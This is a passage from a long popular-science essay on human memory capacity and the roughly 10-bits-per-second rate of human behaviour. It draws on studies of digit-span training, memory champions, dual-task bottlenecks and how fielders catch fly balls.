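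Zheng and Meister's sum counts how strong each connection is but leaves out which neurons it joins, and this wiring can store information too. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that a synapse free to choose among n possible targets can store up to log2 n bits in that choice. Even on the absurd assumption that every synapse could attach to any of the brain's 10^11 neurons, this would add 37 bits per synapse and bring the total to about half a petabyte, a fifth of Reber's figure. The same paper cautions that such sums describe what an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, and may recover much less.

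### What people actually take in

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory from memory tests rather than by counting synapses. As Merkle (1988) recounts in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they took tests that could detect even vague memories, such as multiple-choice questions. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for good guessing. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying it, and got close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Over 70 years of sixteen-hour days, that makes about 3 × 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

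Zheng and Meister reached a similar scale by instead estimating how much information a person could take in. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the rate of a champion at memorising playing cards, but their own figure for the record holder is nearer 18 bits a second, which would give a total of 7 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes. They estimate that the synapses have room for about 10,000 times as much as anyone ever needs to store.

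| What the estimate counts | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Every nerve impulse in a lifetime (von Neumann, as Merkle reports) | 10^20 | 12.5 million terabytes |
| Unclear (Reber) | 2 × 10^16 | 2.5 petabytes |
| The strength of every synapse (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10^14 | About 50 terabytes |
| Everything a person could take in over 100 years (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10^10 | Under 4 gigabytes |
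| What people retain from a lifetime's experience (Landauer) | Over 10^9 | A few hundred megabytes |

These numbers differ so much because they measure different things. Most nerve impulses leave no lasting trace, so counting them all is a poor way to estimate storage. Counting synapses gives an estimate of the brain's capacity, and only Landauer measured how much people could show they still knew. He titled a 1988 reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. His estimate doesn't contradict those based on synapses, because a brain might use thousands of synapses to store one bit reliably.

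The low estimates could still be missing a great deal. Landauer did not measure what people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle, and Reber told Scientific American that the brain also holds much that people aren't aware of, including how to speak, move and feel. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning may involve surprisingly little information. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180. Learning that takes log2(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. The calculation is reasonable for the orientation of stripes, but it can't limit what else a brain might learn unconsciously. The estimate in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* suggests that language, at least, takes up little memory.

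### Sixteen digits

A random decimal digit carries log2 10, or 3.32 bits, so a sixteen-digit number carries about 53 bits. Real card numbers carry a little less, because the opening digits identify the issuer and the last digit is calculated from the others. Fifty-three bits is about one part in 10^13 of the synapse estimate and one part in 20 million of Landauer's much smaller estimate. Lack of space would not explain why Alexander forgot his card number, even if every estimate in the table were a thousand times too high.

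A more likely reason is that he never properly learned it. At Landauer's rate, learning the number's 53 bits takes 27 seconds of study. Most people have no reason to study a card number, since they can copy it from the card four digits at a time and forget each group after typing it. Reber compared the brain to an iPod with infinite storage, whose owner must still upload every song and find it again to play it.

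People can also fail to retrieve a number they have stored. Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues note in *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (2021) that memory theorists usually attribute long-term forgetting to failed retrieval, changes of context and interference from other memories. Card numbers are especially prone to interference because they all use the same ten digits, as do phone numbers and PINs, and the bank may send a new one every few years.

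A brain can lose a memory, such as a number, even when it is far from full. It stores new memories by changing synapses that may already be helping to store old ones, whereas a computer can write a new file to an empty part of the disk. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) point out in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that when synapses have only a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones.

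### From seven digits to eighty-two

In May 1978 the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began training a student, Steve Faloon, to remember digits. *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson's account in Nautilus, describes Faloon as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. An experimenter read out one digit a second, and Faloon then repeated the list. If he got it right, the next list was one digit longer; if not, one digit shorter.

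Faloon began with an average span of seven digits. He reached eight or nine by setting aside the first few digits in groups of three and repeating the rest to himself. On the fourth day he told the experimenters he could go no further, but on the fifth he passed ten. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that he reached 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) gives his final best as 82.

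On the fifth day, Faloon, a keen distance runner, started to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group couldn't be a time, he made it an age, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. Psychologists call this chunking. It combines several items into one familiar unit, leaving fewer units to remember.

Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by giving Faloon lists that he couldn't turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20 per cent. When every group of digits made a plausible time, his span rose by more than 25 per cent.

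Chunking alone would not have taken Faloon to 82 digits, which still make more than twenty groups. He also needed a way to keep the groups in order. Before each list, he decided how to divide it. He combined the groups of three or four digits into larger groups, and later combined those into larger groups again. Another volunteer turned digits into dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3.42 p.m., and at first she improved as quickly as Faloon. But she tried to hold all her chunks in mind at once instead of grouping them, and never got beyond about 18 digits, or four chunks. She gave up after about 100 hours.

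Chase and Ericsson concluded that Faloon's short-term memory reliably held only three or four units throughout his training, and that he had learned to move digits into long-term memory within seconds. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds between hearing a list and repeating it, he lost only the last few digits.

His later sessions also show how much forgetting can be a failure to retrieve what is still in memory. At the end of an hour's session, Faloon could usually recall about 80 per cent of the digit groups he had heard. Once, the experimenters asked him to keep trying, and after about an hour he had recalled all but one group.

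### Memory champions

Faloon invented his own method, but most competitors in memory championships use the method of loci, which has been known since ancient Greece. They imagine walking along a familiar route and leaving a vivid image of each item at a landmark, then imagine the walk again to recall the list. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* studied memory athletes who can learn 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake. To memorize numbers or playing cards, competitors must first learn a fixed image for each card or group of digits.

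In speed cards, competitors study a shuffled deck and later reproduce its order. Zheng and Meister cite a record of 12.74 seconds of study, set in 2018. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2^226, so the record holder learned about 226 bits, more than four credit card numbers contain, and retained them until recall began five minutes after the deck first appeared. In another event, competitors have five minutes to memorize random ones and zeros. The record as of 2024 was 1,467 digits.

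| Level | Remembering numbers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | About 7 digits, heard once at one a second |
| Own best | 8 or 9 for Faloon before he found his method, 82 after two years |
| Demonstrated ceiling | 1,467 binary digits in five minutes of study |
| Hardware capacity | About 50 terabytes, as an upper limit |
| Task optimum | Every digit, however long the list |

Ordinary people can learn the champions' method. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues trained novices in the method of loci for half an hour a day over six weeks. The novices remembered about 26 words from a list of 72 before training and about 62 afterwards. Comparison groups that practised a different memory task or did nothing improved far less. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, a review, cites Dresler's work as a sign that such training can reorganise large networks in the brain.

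This kind of practice improves a narrow skill. After all his practice with digits, Faloon could still remember only about seven letters. Norris, Hall and Gathercole tested whether training has broader benefits in *Can short-term memory be trained?* (2019). They randomly assigned 80 adults to practise remembering digits, practise one of two visual tasks or do no training. After 20 sessions, those who had practised with digits on a screen were better at remembering digits on a screen, but had no advantage with letters on a screen or digits read aloud. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images, and their gains generalised only a little.

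Chao Lu set a Guinness record by reciting 67,890 digits of pi. He linked each pair of digits from 00 to 99 with an image and made up stories from the images (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist*). Yet *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits* (2009) found that his digit span was normal. He needed to set his own pace, and he spent thousands of hours memorising. The 67,890 digits come to about 28 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

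Practice explains much of the gap between ordinary people and champions. The method of loci also gives the emulation explanation some support. Zheng and Meister call it an "esoteric hack" that fits strings of digits into a brain built for navigation. But Faloon went from recalling seven digits to 82 by treating them as running times, which are neither places nor pictures. Both methods connect meaningless digits to something the person already knows well.

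### Ten thousand pictures

People can remember pictures without any special method. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over several days, for a few seconds each, and later tested whether they could tell them from new ones. *Visual memory*, a recent review, puts their accuracy above 90 per cent, although the figure usually cited for the full set is 83 per cent. On a two-choice test, 83 per cent correct implies that they recognised about 6,600 of the pictures and guessed the rest. The review also describes people who recognised their classmates' yearbook portraits decades after leaving school.

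In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues tested how much detail such memories contain. They showed adults 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* reports that the adults chose correctly 93 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object. They did nearly as well when it showed a different example of the same kind of object, so they had remembered more than "a mug" or "a chair". The childhood study found that four- and six-year-olds also store a great deal of visual detail, so years of deliberate practice are unlikely to explain the adults' performance.

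This feat looks less superhuman when measured in bits. Brady and colleagues used a model of Landauer's to calculate that people would need a 13.8-bit code for each picture to score 93 per cent. Four pictures therefore carry about as much information as one card number, and all 2,500 come to 34,500 bits, or about 4 kilobytes.

By this measure, an untrained adult looking at pictures of household objects for three seconds each stores about 1,400 bits every five minutes, almost the same as the world record for binary digits.

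The comparison makes the adults look better than they should, because their task was easier. They only had to choose between two pictures in front of them, while the champion had to recall every digit in order without prompts. Many people who can't recite their card number could probably pick it out from two. Even so, the result suggests that turning digits into images works so well because almost everyone can store images quickly. People's trouble with numbers seems to come largely from how the numbers are presented and how people have to recall them.

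### Photographic memory

Remembering thousands of pictures is different from having a photographic memory, which would let someone glance at a page and later read it off as if it were still there. Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for photographic memory weak at best. They argue that if people with this ability existed, they would win every medal at memory championships. The argument isn't conclusive, since such people might never enter, but none of the memory records requires a photographic memory.

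The best scientific evidence for photographic memory is a 1970 report on a single person. The test used pairs of 100-by-100 random-dot images, in which a hidden shape appears only when each eye sees a different image and the brain combines the two. The subject reportedly combined the two images despite seeing them on different days. This would mean retaining roughly 10,000 bits from two minutes of viewing, about seven times the record for memorizing binary digits, in less than half the time. The remembered image would also have to enter a very early stage of vision, where the brain merges the signals from the two eyes. Such a remarkable claim should have prompted many follow-up experiments, but Zheng and Meister found no supporting reports in the half-century since.

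A more familiar example is an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. His drawings are very intricate, but he does not get every building's details right. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if he placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would need to remember only about 10,000 bits. He would have had 45 minutes in the air to learn them, and the binary champion could memorise as many in about 35 minutes.

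## How fast people take in and act on information

Record-setting memorisers take in about 5 to 18 bits a second, depending on the event. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, found similar rates in tasks that have little to do with memory. Their paper, published in Neuron in December 2024, estimates the rate of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second. They ran no new experiments. Zheng told Caltech Magazine, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that she did not believe the figure at first, so she went through a century of published measurements.

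### How to count bits in behaviour

The method starts from an observer's uncertainty about what a person will do next. If the person might take any of several actions, each with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy:

H = −Σ p log2 p

A choice between two equally likely actions carries 1 bit of information. If one of the actions is 90 per cent likely, the choice carries 0.47 bits on average, because an observer would usually guess it correctly.

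A person's measured information rate depends on how finely the observer divides up their actions. A hand movement measured in microns has far more possible outcomes than the same movement measured in centimetres. Zheng and Meister therefore fix a task first and count only the differences that affect success at it. For a typist copying a manuscript, it matters which key she presses but not whether the press lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds. Her information rate is the observer's uncertainty about her actions, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer could also see the manuscript. That remaining uncertainty is zero if she makes no mistakes.

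Their main example is a typist who manages 120 words a minute:

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit of information for someone who has read the text before it. If all the keys on a thirty-key keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry almost 5 bits, and someone typing at the same speed would have an information rate about five times higher. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when they copy random letters.

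Stella Pajunas typed 216 words in a minute on an electric typewriter in 1946, or about 18 bits a second. Most people type much more slowly. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study cited by The New York Times (2024) averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

| Level | Typing English |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | 51 words a minute, about 4 bits a second |
| Own best | Unknown for the volunteers |
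| Demonstrated ceiling | 216 words in a minute, about 18 bits a second |
| Hardware capacity | About 10^15 operations a second (Carlsmith) |
| Task optimum | Every character right, as fast as the keyboard can register them |

Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that information enters the brain at about the same rate even when no fingers are involved. This was his reply to the objection that the typist's fingers are holding her back. His evidence includes blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection. A cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Blindfolded solvers also tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which would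 be a strange coincidence if the hands were much slower than the eyes.

### From five bits a second to fifty

| Activity | Bits a second | What Zheng and Meister count |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | Each digit recalled |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | About 5 | Which of up to ten lamps lit up |
| Tetris at the highest level | About 7 | Where and which way round each piece lands |
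| Typing English | 10 | 1 bit a character |
| Professional StarCraft, a fast strategy game | 10 | 1 bit an action |
| Moving the forearm between targets | 10–12 | How far and how precisely it moves |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | Which arrangement it is in |
| Listening to English | About 13 | 1 bit a character |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | Which order it is in |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 1 bit a character |
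| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | The information in each syllable |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Which of 1,000 nouns each drawing shows |

Some of this variation comes from how the rates are calculated. Listening and speaking use the same language at similar speeds, yet one rate is three times the other. The figure of 39 accounts for how well one syllable predicts the next but ignores most other clues in a sentence. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the true rate must be lower.

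The highest entry, for object recognition, comes from a 1956 experiment. Fifty people saw sixteen line drawings at once for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one, most recognised two, and one person recognised three on a single trial. Picking one noun out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, so two drawings make 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits a second. However, this calculation counts only the half second the drawings were on the screen. People can keep working out what they saw after a picture disappears, and if that took another second and a half, the rate would be 10 bits a second.

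Reading is harder to explain away because it is scored the same way as typing. Zheng and Meister assume that the eyes take in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, give a lower reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or 20 bits a second. That is still twice the typist's rate, but it measures how much text the reader sees, not how much they absorb.

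Two of the lower entries in Zheng and Meister's table look too low. A T-shaped Tetris piece can land in about 36 ways, which is 5.2 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second. That gives an upper limit of 16 to 21 bits a second. Their figure of 7 seems to come from multiplying 36 by the number of pieces a second before taking the logarithm. For StarCraft, they credit a champion with 1,000 actions a minute at 1 bit each, which is 16.7 bits a second, but they list 10.

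The evidence therefore fits a range better than a single rate. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives roughly 5 to 20 bits a second, and Xie and Alanwar collected other estimates of conscious processing of about 40 and 52 bits a second. All the measurements of deliberate activity are below 100 bits a second.

### Balance and posture

Every activity in the table involves deliberate choices, but much of what people do doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the paper leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in Nature Neuroscience, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. They argue that the unconscious control of movement occupies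 most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord, and that more information flows through it than through everything else a person does. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of the reply, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for this unconscious control.

The brain-implant company Paradromics offers a number for posture. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, allows each group ten positions and records them ten times a second:

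14 × log2 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

Like counting the keys on a keyboard, this estimate ignores how predictable each choice is. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, and knowing the position of one joint makes its neighbours' positions much easier to predict, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher, because ten positions is a crude description of a shoulder.

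Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, defends Zheng and Meister's low figure as a measure of how often people update their high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. The solver must also position the fingers, steady the grip and correct by touch, but these actions carry out a choice that Zheng and Meister have already counted.

That works for the cube, where only the turns matter, but less well for someone crossing a stream on wet stones, where small ankle corrections decide whether the person stays dry. By Zheng and Meister's own rule, those corrections should count. They leave out activities such as dancing, for which they say a rate would be hard to define. The nearest they have to a measurement of automatic movement is from a tethered fly, whose attempts to turn as the scene rotated around it carried 0.62 bits a second.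 That figure covers one direction of movement in an insect, so we can't use it to determine the rate for people.

Sauerbrei does accept the estimate for conscious tasks and memories, where he called the argument "pretty airtight". His objection doesn't affect the comparison with the figures for arithmetic, chess and cards, since those are all conscious tasks, but it rules out treating 10 bits a second as the speed of the whole brain.

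### A hundred million to one

Zheng and Meister compare this trickle with what the senses can supply. A cone, the kind of cell in the eye that handles daylight and colour, produces a voltage with a range about 100 times larger than its random noise. The voltage can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula from information theory then gives the cone's capacity:

20 × log2(100²) ≈ 270 bits a second

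The 6 million cones in an eye have a total capacity of about 1.6 billion bits a second. Rounded to a billion, that is 10^8 times the roughly 10 bits a second at which people act, a ratio Meister calls "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

The ratio falls if we measure a little further along, at the million fibres leaving the eye. Even if each fibre fired 50 pulses a second at 2 bits a pulse, together they would carry only 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, based on recordings from guinea pigs, that puts a human retina's output nearer 10 million bits a second. That would reduce the ratio to a million.

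The comparison is also uneven because the figure for the cones is a maximum under ideal conditions, while the figure for typing is a rate someone actually achieved. When a person looks at a white wall, millions of cones send nearly the same signal, so the eye delivers far less information than it could.

A large gap would remain after all these corrections, but part of it is unsurprising. Recognising a face, for example, means ignoring the lighting, the angle and the background. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took in pictures of about 1.2 million bits each and sorted them into 1,000 categories, so it put out at most 10 bits a picture, and nobody considers this a paradox. Zheng and Meister are more puzzled by the parts of the brain that handle the 10 bits a second left after the senses have filtered their input. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions,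 has about a billion neurons, and a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second.

### More neurons would not obviously help

Individual neurons are surprisingly precise. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of the visual feature it responds to most strongly to within a millisecond, and in some experiments one neuron in a monkey's cortex distinguished two images as accurately as the monkey itself did. Zheng and Meister therefore reject the idea that the brain needs thousands of neurons to make up for the unreliability of each one.

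There is also little evidence that the brain keeps many spare copies of each neuron in case some die. In the primate retina, only one neuron of each type covers any given point in the visual field, with very little overlap. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field, which should not happen if spare neurons could take over.

Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited mental resource. Zheng and Meister ask what that resource is, since it can't simply be neurons. A realistic model of a simple decision needs about 2,000 neurons, and the image-recognition network AlexNet used 650,000 artificial ones. The prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for about 1,500 AlexNets or, by Zheng and Meister's count, 5,000 fruit flies.

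They consider the difference between parallel and serial processing a more promising explanation. The visual cortex analyses an image with about 10,000 modules working in parallel, whereas deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. At a noisy party, the ear takes in every voice, but people can follow only one conversation. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand simultaneous trains of thought, at 10 bits a second each, would total 10,000 bits a second. This distinction describes the problem more precisely but doesn't explain why thought is serial.

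Evolution may explain the limit. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can be in only one place and go in only one direction at a time, so it gains nothing from following two routes at once. If human thought reuses this old machinery to move among ideas, it may have inherited the restriction. This is a version of the emulation explanation and, like it, is plausible but hard to test. It also doesn't identify anything in today's brain that enforces the limit.

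Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain's billions of neurons may be there to reconnect the right inputs and outputs several times a second as a person switches between tasks. Making a cup of tea, for example, involves about 45 brief subtasks, each of which needs different information from the eyes and different hand movements. Most laboratory experiments would miss this switching because they have a person or animal repeat one simple task for hours.

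### Two tasks in quick succession

The best evidence that deliberate thought proceeds one step at a time comes from experiments with two very easy tasks. A participant might hear a tone and say whether it was high or low, then see a letter and press the matching key. When the letter comes a second after the tone, people do both tasks at their normal speed. As the gap shrinks, they still respond promptly to the tone, but they respond to the letter more slowly, often by 300 milliseconds or more. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, after the brief interval in which a nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again.

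The two tasks use different senses and different muscles, so the conflict must lie somewhere between. The psychologist Harold Pashler argued that people can recognise one signal while acting on another, but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that recognising a signal takes 150 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and making it takes 100, so that either task alone takes 450. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the timetable is:

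| Milliseconds after the tone | Tone | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Still recognising it | Appears |
| 150 | Starts choosing | Still recognising it |
| 200 | Still choosing | Recognised, but has to wait |
| 350 | Choice made | Starts choosing |
| 450 | Speaks | Still choosing |
| 550 | Finished | Choice made |
| 650 | Finished | Presses the key |

The key press comes 600 milliseconds after the letter, 150 later than normal.

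These times are invented, but experimenters have tested the model's predictions. Making the letter fainter, so that it takes 50 milliseconds longer to recognise, should not delay the key press, because the letter would have had to wait that long anyway. If choosing the key takes 50 milliseconds longer, the press should come a full 50 milliseconds later. Pashler and others found broadly this pattern.

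The model also roughly explains the low bit rate. If each choice occupies the bottleneck for a fifth of a second, a person can make five choices a second. At one or two bits a choice, that comes to 5 or 10 bits a second. The lamp experiments suggest a similar rate, since each doubling of the number of lamps adds one bit to the choice and roughly a fifth of a second to the response.

With practice, some people can do two tasks at once with little loss in performance. In 1972 Alan Allport and colleagues had skilled pianists play unfamiliar music from a score while repeating aloud prose they heard through headphones. After a little practice they could do both about as well as either alone. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that after five practice sessions, some people could do two simple laboratory tasks together with almost no delay. David Meyer and David Kieras argued that people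 in the standard experiment queue the tasks partly because the instructions tell them to prioritize the first. The bottleneck is real for new or changing tasks, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every choice must pass through a fixed piece of brain anatomy.

### Why a parallel brain might work in series

Jonathan Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and their colleagues have a theory that explains both the bottleneck and the effect of practice. In their view, tasks interfere with each other because they use the same representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things like a colour or a word.

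The Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, is a standard example of conflicting responses. Xie and Alanwar recount that in the original experiment, people took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares but 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words. When the word "red" is printed in green, the word and the ink prompt different answers, and the habit of reading is stronger.

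Suppose someone has to read a word aloud while pressing a key for its ink colour. The tasks can interfere even though one links words to the voice and the other links colours to the hand, because the person has also learned to say the names of colours. Once the brain has made both the word and the colour available, and has both the voice and the hand ready to respond, the colour can also affect what the person says. The simplest way to prevent such mix-ups is to do one task at a time.

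A brain could avoid the problem by giving each task its own representations. In simulations, Musslick and colleagues found that this lets a neural network run several tasks at once, but the network learns each of them more slowly. Sharing representations speeds up learning but limits multitasking. A child who has learned to recognise digits can use the same ability to count, add, read a clock and dial a phone number. Serial thinking would then be a side effect of the sharing that lets people learn quickly.

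The theory also suggests why having a billion neurons doesn't let a person follow a thousand trains of thought at once. Cohen's group calculated in 2014 that even modest overlap severely limits how many tasks a network can run at the same time, and that enlarging the network raises the limit very little. On this account, long practice helps because it gradually gives a frequently used task its own pathway, which would explain the pianists' performance.

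The models are much simpler than a brain. They show that a learning system could benefit from doing tasks one at a time, but they don't establish that the human limit arose this way. Even so, the theory improves on explanations based on limited resources in general because it identifies what is scarce. The brain has plenty of neurons, but each representation can serve only one purpose at a time.

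### Sums and chess moves

The problem 47 × 86 contains four digits, or about 13 bits. At 10 bits a second, a person could take it in, or give the answer, in little more than a second. The players of the phone game would need about 15 seconds for the four single-digit products alone. Even Shukla, who multiplied two eight-digit numbers in 15.5 seconds, processed the 53 bits in the question at only 3.4 bits a second. Both rates are well below 10 bits a second, so the limit on information rate isn't what slows the players or Shukla down.

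The serial bottleneck explains more, because a person has to calculate the four products in turn, although none depends on the others and a machine could calculate them all at once. Early results therefore pile up in working memory. The bottleneck doesn't account for all the time, because four choices at a fifth of a second each would take less than a second. Most of an ordinary person's slowness must come from the individual steps, which practice can speed up. Shukla manages about eight operations a second, faster than the bottleneck should allow. He has probably learned to treat several steps as one, or to let some overlap.

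In chess the output rate matters even less. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so specifying one takes about 5 bits, or half a second at 10 bits a second. Players often spend several minutes on a move. The serial limit does restrict them during that time, since even grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. But it applies only to the moves they consciously consider, and the brain may do a great deal of parallel work to bring those few moves to mind.

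A low output rate is almost no guide to how much computation produced the output. AlexNet needed more than a billion arithmetic operations to produce its 10 bits of output. A chess engine can examine millions of positions before playing a move, which carries the same 5 bits as one a beginner picks at random.

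## Catching, seeing and driving

If the emulation explanation is right, people should do much better at tasks their brains evolved for than at arithmetic or memorising cards. Catching a ball is the usual example. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the brain solves "really complicated differential equations in milliseconds" every time someone catches one. If so, everybody has a fast equation-solver in their head, and we would need to explain why nobody can use it to multiply 47 by 86.

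### Does catching a ball take calculus?

A differential equation describes how something changes from moment to moment. The equations for a ball in flight are simple if we ignore air resistance. The ball's horizontal speed stays the same, while gravity reduces its upward speed by 9.8 metres per second every second. Fielders usually catch the ball on the run, arriving at the same moment it does. A fielder who solved the equations could instead work out early in the flight where the ball would land, run there and wait.

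In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a rule that would get them there without any prediction. It uses the ball's elevation angle, α, which is the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Suppose the ball travels horizontally at speed v and stays up for T seconds, and the fielder is standing where it will land. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). So:

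tan α = ½gt(T − t) ÷ v(T − t) = gt ÷ 2v

The time remaining cancels out, and tan α rises at a steady rate. For a fielder standing anywhere else, it doesn't. A ball that travels at 15 metres a second and stays up for 3 seconds lands 45 metres away, and three fielders who stood still would see this:

| Fielder's distance from the bat | Rise in tan α, first second | Rise in tan α, next second | Where the ball lands |
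|---|---|---|---|
| 35 metres | 0.49 | 1.47 | Behind the fielder |
| 45 metres | 0.33 | 0.33 | At the fielder's feet |
| 55 metres | 0.25 | 0.15 | In front of the fielder |

The fielder therefore only has to run back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation. The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed or distance, and the same rule corrects for wind.

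McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, objected that people are bad at judging acceleration. Because people are good at noticing curves, they suggested that fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line against the background. In one experiment, two students with some outfield experience were filmed from a tower as they caught balls launched from about 50 metres away. In the 28 catches analysed, 71 per cent of the running paths curved and 75 per cent varied in speed as the straight-line rule predicts. Only 3 per cent showed the constant speed that Chapman's rule predicts for an ideal ball. The straight-line rule also explains why fielders run into walls, since by following it they can tell that they are on course for the ball, but not when or where they will meet it.

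A second experiment, with a camera on the fielder's shoulder, was less decisive. The ball's image moved in nearly a straight line, but tan α also rose at an almost perfectly constant rate, as Chapman's rule requires.

Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested the two rules against each other by making virtual balls fly in physically impossible ways. According to Brown University (2010), twelve college baseball and softball players wearing headsets chased these balls around a 40-foot-square room, and their movements fitted Chapman's rule. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

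They may do some, though. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) analysed how eleven people ran when virtual gravity was 10 per cent stronger or weaker than normal. Chapman's rule, extended to cover sideways movement, predicted the wrong changes in their paths. A model that predicted the landing point from gravity did better, as long as it gave normal gravity about a fifth of the weight and the simulated gravity the rest. However, the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight and the participants had to judge when it would land, which may have encouraged them to predict. Another result is also consistent with some prediction. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that Chapman's rule does not explain how people judge whether a ball is within reach.

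Even prediction takes very little calculation. In Aguado and López-Moliner's model, the flight time at launch is:

2 × ball's width × rate at which α rises ÷ (g × angle the ball fills in the eye)

For a football 0.22 metres wide and 40 metres away, with α rising by 0.43 radians a second, that takes a handful of multiplications and gives 2 × 0.22 × 0.43 ÷ (9.81 × 0.0055), or 3.5 seconds.

A fielder whose path fits a simple rule might still be predicting the ball's flight. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a catcher that continually predicted where the ball would go and planned the best response, allowing for its own uncertainty. When the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, its path matched the published rules for how people catch. When the ball was too fast for that, the catcher turned its back and ran, as Willie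 Mays did in a famous catch in the 1954 World Series. The simulation solved a demanding optimisation problem at every step, but a brain may not, since evolution or practice could have found the same solution without any planning.

None of this gives much support to the idea that the brain unconsciously solves equations. A fielder can end up in the right place without solving the differential equations that describe the ball's flight, just as the ball falls without solving them. McBeath and colleagues point out that houseflies chase moving targets by a similar method, and a housefly has fewer than a million neurons. Much of the brain's work in catching probably goes into picking out a small white ball against a crowd, keeping the eyes on it while running, and getting a hand to the right place. These tasks may well take enormous computing power, but there is no reason to think the same machinery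 could multiply numbers.

### Seeing a single photon

People are good at catching, a natural task, but this doesn't show how close they come to the best possible result. Vision in the dark has a clear physical limit, because light comes in indivisible units called photons. A single rod cell, the eye's detector for dim light, responds to one photon. In the 1940s Selig Hecht and colleagues found that people could report flashes of about five to seven photons.

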